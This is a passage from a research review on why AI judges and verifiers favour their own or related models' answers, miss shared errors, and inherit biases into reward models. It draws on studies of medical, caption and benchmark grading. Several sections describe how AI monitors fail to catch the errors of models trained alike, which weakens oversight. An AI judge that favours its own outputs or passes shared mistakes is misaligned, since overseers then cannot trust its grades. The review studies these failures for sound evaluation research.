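| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 6 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 0 | 7.6 |

Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair on the usual measure, but that measure correlates almost perfectly with the quality of the families' answers (r = 0.95). On the corrected measure, Qwen and Yi are level, and the average bias across families is 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Awuni and colleagues compare this average with the typical gap of about one point between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of models. The two scales differ, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of the bias's size.

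Awuni and colleagues also checked whether the judges were responding to real differences in quality. Two people compared 400 of the pairs without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. Adding their shared verdicts to a regression barely changed the family effect (its coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382). This is some evidence that differences in quality don't explain the effect, but the AI judges matched those verdicts only 57% of the time, so they judged quality quite differently from the humans.

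A bigger problem is that the judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers changed places, and the Gemma judge reversed 78.8%. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, it will reverse itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. Gemma must therefore have been following position. A judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q reverses itself with probability q² + (1 − q)², and 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88. Reversed verdicts also hide any family preference on those pairs, because they count as half a win for each side. On the pairs with stable verdicts, the family effect was 21.1 points, but selecting those pairs gives more weight to the steadier judges, especially Qwen.

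The correction removes differences between the answers but not differences in ability between the judges, which matters most for Yi. A Yi judge that chose at random would give its own family 50% support and reverse about half its verdicts. The actual Yi judge gave 49.7% support and reversed 53.4% of its verdicts. Because the other judges favoured Yi's answers less often, random verdicts from the Yi judge would look like a preference for its own family. Random verdicts can't explain Qwen's result, because they would have lowered its support for its own family towards 50%. When Awuni and colleagues left the Qwen judge out, the average effect fell to 3.7 points.

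### Eight judges of medical answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested self-preference directly in newer models. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 clinical questions that practising US doctors had submitted to an online service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, seeing them in random order and without model names.

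The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average position that the seven other judges gave an answer minus the position given by the model that wrote it. Position 1 is best, so a score of 1 means the model placed its own answer one position higher than the other judges did on average. The table's second and third columns are calculated from the published average positions and win rates.

| Judge | Position of its answers, by the other judges | Position by its own ranking | Answer Rank Bias | Own-answer win rate |
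|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. A judge's win rate in its own rankings doesn't show this difference. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it best. The two Qwen models mostly ranked themselves near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other judges ranked them.

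Differences in the judges' ability also complicate these figures. A judge that ranked at random would place every model at 4.5 on average, so it would raise weak answers and lower strong ones, including its own. Random error may therefore account for some of the Qwen judges' apparent self-preference. A fair judge that was more consistent than the rest could also put Opus first nearly every time. Opus's score was close to its limit too, since an answer that the others place at 2.0 can rise by only one position. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is much harder to explain by ability, because the other judges put its answers near the middle, where random error would leave them, while Sol put them close to the top.

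A judge's scores can even suggest the opposite bias from its rankings. Each judge also scored the answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and three other criteria. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. This can happen when a judge scores every answer harshly.

The effect doesn't depend on the marking criteria. When Ansari and colleagues asked the models to rank answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone, the effect averaged 1.26 positions. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, when the same models judged consultations they had held with a simulated patient, and it didn't clearly change with the length of the consultation.

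The study cannot show which judges were right, because the doctors' review of the answers is incomplete. Sol may have identified merits in its own answers that seven other models missed. It is less likely that all eight judges were right about their own answers and that the other judges were wrong every time.

### Image captions

Koyama and colleagues looked for the same bias in models that handle images. Twelve models each wrote one caption for each of 4,500 images. Each model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written captions to compare against and once without, for a total of nearly 1.3 million scores. Because some judges are more generous than others, the researchers put each judge's scores on a common scale. For each model's captions, they then measured how many standard deviations each judge's score was from the average of the twelve judges.

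All twelve models scored their own captions above that average, whether or not the human captions were included. If each model had an independent, even chance of scoring its own captions above or below the average, all twelve would score them above it about once in 4,000 tries. InternVL2.5-8B had the largest gap, at 3.02 standard deviations, and GPT-4o had one of the smallest, at 0.55.

It is hard to tell from these scores how large the self-preference is in actual marks. Among twelve values, none can be more than about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, so InternVL's score is close to the maximum. This shows that the other judges gave similar marks and InternVL gave a higher one, but the difference in marks could still be small. One unusual judge can also distort a score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest self-preference, 0.49, largely because another judge, LLaVA-1.5, marked Qwen's captions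 very harshly and so widened the spread. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's score was 0.93.

The models also showed signs of family preference. Four of them are built on Qwen language models, and 9 of their 12 verdicts on one another were favourable. If each verdict were a coin toss, 9 or more would be favourable about 7% of the time, but 9 was the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models that inherited some of its training data or components. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other, although they come from different developers. Koyama and colleagues suspect overlapping training data is the reason but can't check, because GPT-4o's data are secret.

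### Studies that report little bias

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) grades how models respond to 500 prompts that involve risks to children. Three AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, score each response, and a weighted average of their scores determines whether it is acceptable. Because the benchmark also tests these three models, the researchers checked whether each judge failed responses from its own family less often than those from other families, and saw no strong pattern.

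But this check has the same flaw as the raw win rate. On the benchmark's own grading, GPT-5.4 failed 58% of the prompts and Opus 4.6 failed 7%. With a gap that wide, a GPT judge could be lenient towards GPT-5.4 and still fail it more often than it failed any other model. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran a regression on 7,489 separate verdicts, controlling for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. Judges were more lenient towards their own family, with the odds of failing a response about 30% lower (a coefficient of −0.350, p = 2 × 10⁻⁹). A response with a 50% chance of failing under a judge from another family would have a 41% chance under a judge from its own.

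That is no smaller than the effect Awuni and colleagues report. Their comparable coefficients run from 0.270 to 0.301, although they measure support instead of failure and are diluted by half-wins. The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because the same response appears once for each judge and the regression as described treats those verdicts as independent. Even with that uncertainty, CAREBench is not evidence that judges are neutral, but it does show that leniency of this size barely changes a ranking when the models are far apart. Opus 4.6, which has 70% of the weight in the benchmark's average, still did well when Krishna-Kumar and colleagues removed it from the panel.

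In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B judge 14 systems' comments on short stories by comparing them. They describe the judges' family preferences as minor. Awuni and colleagues used the same three judges, along with Yi. Some researchers might well call a lean of three to eight points minor, while others report it as their main finding.

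The design of the story study also made such preferences hard to detect. A judge's preference counted only if it held in both orders. Six of the 14 systems were models that Stahl and colleagues had trained to write more constructive comments, which may have made their style less like their families'. The systems also differed a lot in quality. The untrained Qwen systems ranked close to last on all three sets of stories, so a Qwen judge that agreed with the other judges would have looked harsh towards its own family on any measure that ignored quality.

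The studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Those that compare judges on the same answers and adjust for how strict each judge is find that judges somewhat favour answers from their own model or its family. Most of the weak results come from studies that use raw comparisons or count doubtful verdicts as ties. In the medical study, the size of the effect ranged from a third of a position to nearly three positions depending on the judge, so a result for one judge is weak evidence about another.

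### What the judges may be responding to

Hiding model names does not stop judges from favouring their own answers, because the names are not the cause. When Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 questions after labelling each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, self-preference fell from 1.24 positions to 1.15, or about 8%. The labels could matter only to a judge that knows its own name, and models don't always know theirs. The simplest explanation for self-preference is that a judge knows which answer is its own. Even without names, a judge might recognise its own text by the style, as Panickssery and colleagues' results suggest.

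Judges also favour answers written by a sibling model, so recognition of their own text can't fully explain the preference. In the medical study, the two judges from a family placed that family's answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes the model that wrote the answer, so it can't separate self-preference from family preference. But if the sibling were impartial, the average would be only about half of the single-model effect, roughly 0.6. If both published averages weight the judges equally, they imply that a model placed its own answers about 1.4 positions higher than judges from other families did, and its sibling's answers about 1.2 higher.

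Familiarity would explain why judges favour answers from both their own model and its family. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and text with high probabilities throughout is predictable to the model, or has low perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that AI judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. Answers from the judge's own family had a typical probability of about 50% per token, compared with 25% for the rest. When they added predictability to their regression, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

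As Awuni and colleagues say, we can't conclude that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Coefficients in this kind of regression can shift for purely mathematical reasons when a variable is added. Shared training may also make an answer both easier for a judge to predict and closer to what that judge considers good. A test of whether familiarity causes the preference would have to change how predictable an answer is to the judge without changing its quality.

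The evidence on style is thinner. Awuni and colleagues found that overall similarity between texts did not predict a judge's support (p = 0.91), but their measure captures broad meaning and tone, so it would miss habits such as bullet points or hedging. Judges clearly favour longer answers, and in the medical study an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. A model that writes long answers and rewards them would favour itself even without recognising its own writing. But the models showed less self-preference on their longer medical answers and more on their longer consultations, so length doesn't explain both results.

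Some self-preference may be deserved. Awuni and colleagues cite *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and others, 2025), which used tasks with checkable answers and found that part of self-preference reflected answers that were better.

Shared blind spots can also look like self-preference, because unrelated judges mark an answer down for an error that the related judge misses. In one of Koyama and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro had captioned a picture of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of the judges gave the caption lower marks than they usually gave, but Gemini gave it full marks, perhaps because it favoured its own wording or because it misidentified the wood both times.

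## Why do models trained alike miss the same errors?

A judge without an answer key has to work out the right answer itself. If it makes the same mistake as the model it is judging (the solver), the wrong answer will look right, even if the judge doesn't favour the solver.

### A judge that marks by its own answers

Suppose a solver and a judge answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 20 wrong. The judge accepts every answer that matches its own and rejects the rest.

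If the solver's and judge's errors are independent, both are wrong on about 4 questions (20% of 20). If their errors are also spread evenly over the three wrong options, they pick the same wrong option on a third of those, or about 1.3 questions. The judge therefore passes about 7% of the solver's wrong answers. It also rejects 16 of the solver's right answers, because it got those questions wrong itself.

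Now suppose the two models choose the same wrong option on 12 questions, and the judge's other 8 errors are on questions the solver got right.

| | Independent errors | 12 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers passed | 1.3 of 20 (7%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Right answers rejected | 16 of 80 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Accuracy the judge reports (true figure 80%) | 65% | 84% |
| d′ | 2.3 | 1.0 |
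| c | +0.33 | −0.77 |

The score from the judge with shared errors is closer to the truth, but only because its 12 false acceptances and 8 false rejections nearly cancel out. That judge is much worse at finding mistakes. A judge can therefore produce a believable benchmark score and still be a poor choice for catching errors or supplying a training reward.

Shared errors also make the judge look more lenient, although it follows the same rule in both columns.

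### Measuring the overlap

Counting how often two models agree overstates the similarity of good models, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

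CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and then average over all questions. The expected agreement of two independent models is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(n − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option and n is the number of options. CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. It is negative when they agree less often, and it can't exceed 1.

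In the example, each model puts all its probability on one option, so c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. With independent errors, c_obs is also 0.653 and CAPA is 0. With 12 shared errors, the models agree on 84 questions, so CAPA is (0.84 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.54.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges score similar models higher. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in both multiple-choice and written-answer form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's similarity to nine judges, which then marked the written answers as right or wrong without a key. A model's similarity to a judge correlated strongly with the score that judge gave it (r = 0.84 on average). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on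 the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a capable judge, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. The control may be incomplete because it uses accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, while the judges marked written answers.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But the judge in the worked example would show the same pattern without any such preference, because the accuracy it reports is c_obs, which must rise with CAPA when both models' accuracies stay the same. Real judges read a whole answer, but if they partly compare it with their own solution, shared errors would produce at least some of the correlation.

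The researchers also found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Error similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. If this continues, a developer who picks a stronger judge from another company may gain less independence than expected.

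Shared errors also limit what one model can teach another, because a model's answers can't correct a mistake that both models make. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been trained for the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the smaller models' 79.2%. It rose more on tasks where the two models had been less similar to begin with, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy (r = −0.35).

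### Judges overrate weaker models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

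They then applied the rule from the worked example to real answers, using the most accurate model from each developer or architecture as the judge. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own developer or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

The reported accuracy is too high when the judge shares more of the solver's wrong answers than it rejects of the solver's right ones. This is more likely with a weak solver than a strong one, because a weak solver gives more wrong answers that the judge can share and fewer right answers to questions the judge gets wrong. The judge in the example would give a perfect solver only 80%, because it would reject every right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

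A judge's weakness alone does not inflate scores. If errors were independent, the same judge would give a score of 36% to a solver that answered 40 of 100 questions correctly. The overstatement Kim and colleagues found is therefore a sign of shared errors. However, their judges only compared options, and a judge that reads a stronger model's reasoning might recognise that its own answer was wrong.

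### Checking one's own answers, a relative's and a stranger's

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models reason through solutions before accepting or rejecting them. Their main comparison used 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on nine sets of problems. They measured

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy.

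The gain is how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. In the worked example, it is 18 points with independent errors and 6 points with shared errors.

Models gained least from verifying their own answers, somewhat more from verifying those of other models in their family, and most from verifying those of other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that the more a verifier's solutions resembled the solver's in wording and content, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted.

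The comparison of gains is partly unfair to strong models. A model that solves 80% of problems can gain at most 20 percentage points by verifying its own answers, but up to 60 by verifying the answers of a solver that is right 40% of the time. The family labels are also imprecise. The DeepSeek models tested here are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek retrained on solutions from its much larger R1, so some pairs from different families share most of their early training.

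Before answering, a strong model may also have corrected the errors it can recognise. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The remaining errors would mostly be ones the model can't recognise, so checking again would help little.

The type of problem also mattered. Verification helped most on maths and on logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where checking an answer can be quicker than finding it and use a different method. Someone who wrongly divides x² = 3x by x can still discover the mistake by substituting zero. A question about a chemical property usually can't be checked this way, because the verifier needs the same fact that the solver lacked.

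### When the errors are simply hard to find

If a model misses many of its own errors, any verifier might miss them too. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined this using 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps, and then the three models did the same.

Judging from its own results alone, Gemini seems to have trouble checking its own work. It approved 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85.1% in GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other models'. But GPT-5's catch rate was also lowest on Gemini's solutions. Gemini's errors may be subtle, or GPT-5 may share some of Gemini's blind spots. Both models caught errors in Claude's solutions more easily. Claude approved most steps regardless of which model wrote them.

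A missed error can count several times in these figures, because the mathematicians also marked down every later step that relied on it. However, Pandit and colleagues found that on most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have had the same share for both, so the models were catching some of their own mistakes.

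### Separating leniency from blindness to one's own errors

A test of whether a verifier has particular trouble with its own errors has to account for how lenient the verifier is in general and how hard each solver's errors are to catch. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both in a study of medical images. Six open models answered questions about the images, and each model then judged every model's wrong answers without being told which model had written them. Because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance among the 122,364 verdicts was a false acceptance.

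Leaving out some adjustments for individual questions and answers, the regression is

log odds of acceptance = v_j + g_i + d + s_j × [i = j].

Here v_j is how readily verifier j accepts wrong answers from any solver, g_i is how easily solver i's wrong answers get past verifiers in general, and d allows for differences between sets of questions. The last term applies only when the solver and the verifier are the same model. If the Gemini result in *Hard2Verify* came entirely from subtle errors, g would be high for Gemini and s would be zero.

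All six verifiers had a positive s. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when they had written it themselves. If a verifier had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from another model, it would have a 70% to 90% chance of accepting the same answer if it had written it.

Models seem to miss their own errors partly for reasons other than a general preference for their own answers. Jin and colleagues checked this on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones. The first gap is 7.1 points larger (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0), whereas a uniform preference would make the two gaps about equal.

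This is weaker evidence than the main regression. Gemma-4-E4B had a difference of 26 points, while the other five models averaged 3.3 points. Measured in odds ratios, the difference was not significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests, and it was in the opposite direction for four of the six.

A verifier that works out the answer again will tend to agree with its own earlier answers, right or wrong, so the extra acceptance of correct answers isn't necessarily favouritism either. In the worked example, sharing more errors with the solver cut the judge's false rejections from 20% to 10%.

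Having the models answer again without seeing their earlier answers gave a more direct sign of repeated mistakes. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. When a model accepted any earlier answer that matched its new one, it let through 83% to 95% of its wrong answers, depending on the set of questions.

Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model compares its accepted answer with a new one and writes a question about the visible detail that would decide between them. It then examines the image with both answers hidden, before deciding which answer the observation supports. False acceptance fell to 39.5%, from 58.9% with the best alternative they tried. Much of the change came from greater strictness, since the reported averages imply that false rejection rose from about 26% to 38%. Balanced accuracy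 (the average of the verifier's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones) rose from 57.8% to 61.2%.

These models are small, and the verifiers accepted 71% of wrong answers overall, so the exact figures probably don't apply to stronger models. The regression can't show why a model accepts its own errors, but Jin and colleagues name shared blind spots and the style of the answers as possible reasons.

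### Data, architecture, developer or capability?

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate which features of a pair of models are associated with shared errors. For each feature, the table shows the associated change, in percentage points, in how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
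| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not included |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

The regression predicts an overlap of about 40% on Hugging Face (if architectures also differ) and 60% on HELM for two models of average accuracy from different developers, still far above chance. Most of the overlap is therefore present even when models have no known connection.

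Some models from different developers may still be connected. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two, but such close agreement is hard to explain without one. Having the same developer also combines several possible causes, since a company's models usually share data, training methods and staff.

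Architecture alone is probably not the main cause. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that switching from a transformer to Mamba, a different architecture, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. They also found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute. Lu and colleagues' results fit this. They found that after training for reasoning, Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, but were better at checking answers from other model families. However, the training also made the models better solvers, so their remaining errors were probably harder to find.

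The link with accuracy may partly come from mistakes in answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists problems with MMLU-Pro's keys among the errors that later benchmarks inherit. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question where the key is B but all four models tested answered D.

A few miskeyed questions could have a large effect. Suppose 5% of ten-option questions have a wrong key, and two models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If each model truly gets 50% of the questions right, they will give the same answer on about 14% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each gets 90% right, the figure is 71%, because most of their apparent shared errors are correct answers to miskeyed questions. Researchers would see errors become more alike as models improve, even though the real mistakes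 were still independent.

Some wrong options also attract almost everyone. Dividing x² = 3x by x is a common mistake among students, so two models could make it without having learned it from the same text. Kim and Goel and their colleagues calculate chance agreement as if errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, so agreement on any popular wrong option will look like similarity between models. Weak models can also agree because they favour the same answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest common pattern across 24 models, after accounting for overall skill, was a preference for certain letters, mostly in one small Llama model.

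Forecasting has a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions about future events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome. But by this measure, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because their forecasts never vary and the outcomes are the same for both.

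Models can share far more errors than chance predicts and still disagree on many questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even models with nearly equal accuracy disagree on a substantial share of MMLU-Pro and GPQA questions.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Comparing released models can't settle which cause matters most, because those models differ in many ways at once. Existing sets of research models allow cleaner comparisons. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses several, including Pythia and DataDecide, in which some models differ only in the random seed used in training. The overlap in their errors shows how similar one training recipe makes them. DataDecide also includes models trained on two collections of text, C4 and Dolma. If models trained on different collections shared as many errors as models that differed only in seed,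 the choice of collection would matter little. But both collections draw heavily on the web, so features common to all web text could still contribute to the shared errors.

Researchers could separate the effects of early and later training by swapping the later stage between two models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) does this for 32 cognitive biases. It finetunes each of two pretrained models separately on its own instruction data and on the other's, which gives four combinations. The same design would show whether models share more errors when they have the same pretraining or the same instruction data.

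Any such comparison has to match the models on accuracy. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) shows why, using groups of three models that vote on answers. Groups that disagreed more seemed to gain less from voting (a correlation of −0.80), but they gained more when compared with groups that had the same best and average accuracy (+0.26).

The most useful experiment on judges would keep the wrong answer fixed and change which model wrote it. Researchers would record the judge's own answers, find other models that chose the same wrong options, and have the judge mark their solutions alongside its own. If the judge passed both sets equally often, the shared mistake would account for its leniency. If it passed its own more often, authorship or familiar wording would probably be adding to that leniency. Researchers would also include wrong answers the judge had not given, to measure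 how much the shared mistake contributes.

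## How do reward models and judges take on bias from what they were trained on?

Shared training can lead a judge to the same wrong answers as the model it grades. It can also give an evaluator preferences that have little to do with correctness, such as for certain values or a certain style. These preferences are easier to trace in reward models than in chatbots that act as judges, because developers build reward models in a few known steps.

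### How a reward model learns to score

Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and add a small output layer, the value head, which turns the model's internal representation of a text into a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, give the usual loss for one pair:

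L = −log σ(S(c) − S(r)).

Here S(c) is the score of the chosen answer, S(r) is the score of the rejected one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This loss, called the Bradley-Terry loss, treats σ(S(c) − S(r)) as the probability that a rater would choose c over r, and is small when that probability is high.

Suppose a rater compares two answers to x² = 3x and prefers the correct one ("two solutions"), but the reward model scores it 0.4 and the faulty one 1.0. The model gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(−0.6), or 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. The gradient of the loss pushes the correct answer's score up and the faulty answer's down, and its size is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 for each. If a training step moved each score by half of 0.65, the scores would become 0.72 and 0.68, the probability 0.51 and the loss 0.67.

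A real training step changes the model's parameters, so it also changes the scores of other texts that resemble these two. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, the model may learn to reward length. The push on a pair's scores shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly (it is only 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3), and training does little to correct the model's preferences that the pairs never test.

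Bias can come from the base model, from the choices recorded in the preference pairs, or from the model that wrote or labelled the answers.

### Values left over from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for the base model's influence on reward models with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model can score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, which shows what it rewards most. An earlier study by some of the same researchers did this with two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one based on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

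The 2026 study tested ten leading open reward models, all based on Gemma 2 or Llama 3, with 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The study compared how the models ranked words from two lists that psychologists compiled. One list contains agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "ability"), and the other contains communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family").

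When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the models weren't just scoring certain words higher regardless of the prompt. The differences were medium-sized (about 0.4 standard deviations). Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models and five and zero for the Gemma-based ones.

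Christian and colleagues also used a list of moral terms. With positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. This evidence is weaker because the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

The difference between love and freedom was already present in the language models. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave agency and communion words different probabilities in the same way, both before and after instruction training. To compare more models, the researchers treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the token's score is

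½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The score is positive if Llama is more likely to produce the token, and the weight ½(p + q) keeps the score close to zero for tokens that neither model is likely to produce. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings to find out how much preference data it takes to weaken the difference. On about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the difference narrowed at first but levelled off about a third of the way through training, without closing. On another dataset, they tried four amounts of data between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, and needed roughly 100,000 to weaken the difference.

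That figure may not hold for other models. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close the gap. Two reward models from another research group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

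Reward models normally score whole answers, so a preference between single words may matter less in practice than these results suggest. Christian and colleagues cite earlier searches that found similar patterns in longer answers, but they did not test whether the preferences carry over to models trained on the scores.

If reward models inherit biases from their base models, many could share the same biases. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, used Llama 3 models as their base in December 2024. Reward models don't need a Llama base to be accurate, since replacing it with the best model of similar size improved performance by 3% to 14%.

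### When the preference data matter more

Kumar and colleagues studied prefix bias, a change in a reward model's preference caused by a short addition to the text. They put sentences such as "I am a woman." in front of an answer and compared this version with the same answer with a different prefix or none. An unbiased model would choose each version half the time.

One reward model was trained from Llama 2 7B on legal advice from Reddit, with upvotes as the measure of preference. It chose an answer beginning with "I am a woman." over the same answer without that sentence 98.8% of the time, and over the same answer beginning with "I am a man." about 90% of the time. This preference could outweigh the quality of the advice. When only the worse answer began with "I am a woman.", the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 61%.

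Unlike Christian and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues found that training made different base models more alike. Before training, the models' preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large, for example, strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on Reddit data, with about 10,000 examples per forum, the reward models consistently favoured "woman" over the other gender prefixes and, less uniformly, "black" over the other racial ones. Those trained on an Anthropic dataset of machine-written answers instead tended to prefer answers with no prefix. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from the preference data.

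The two results probably differ because the training pairs had more to do with prefixes than with values. On the Reddit data, the reward models scored answers with no prefix lowest. Reddit users often say something about themselves, so the models may have learned that comments with a personal opening get more upvotes. Few pairs in a general preference dataset would depend on whether an answer favors love or freedom, so the loss would seldom correct a preference between them. This would also explain why changing the dataset changed the prefix preferences but made little difference to the gap in values.

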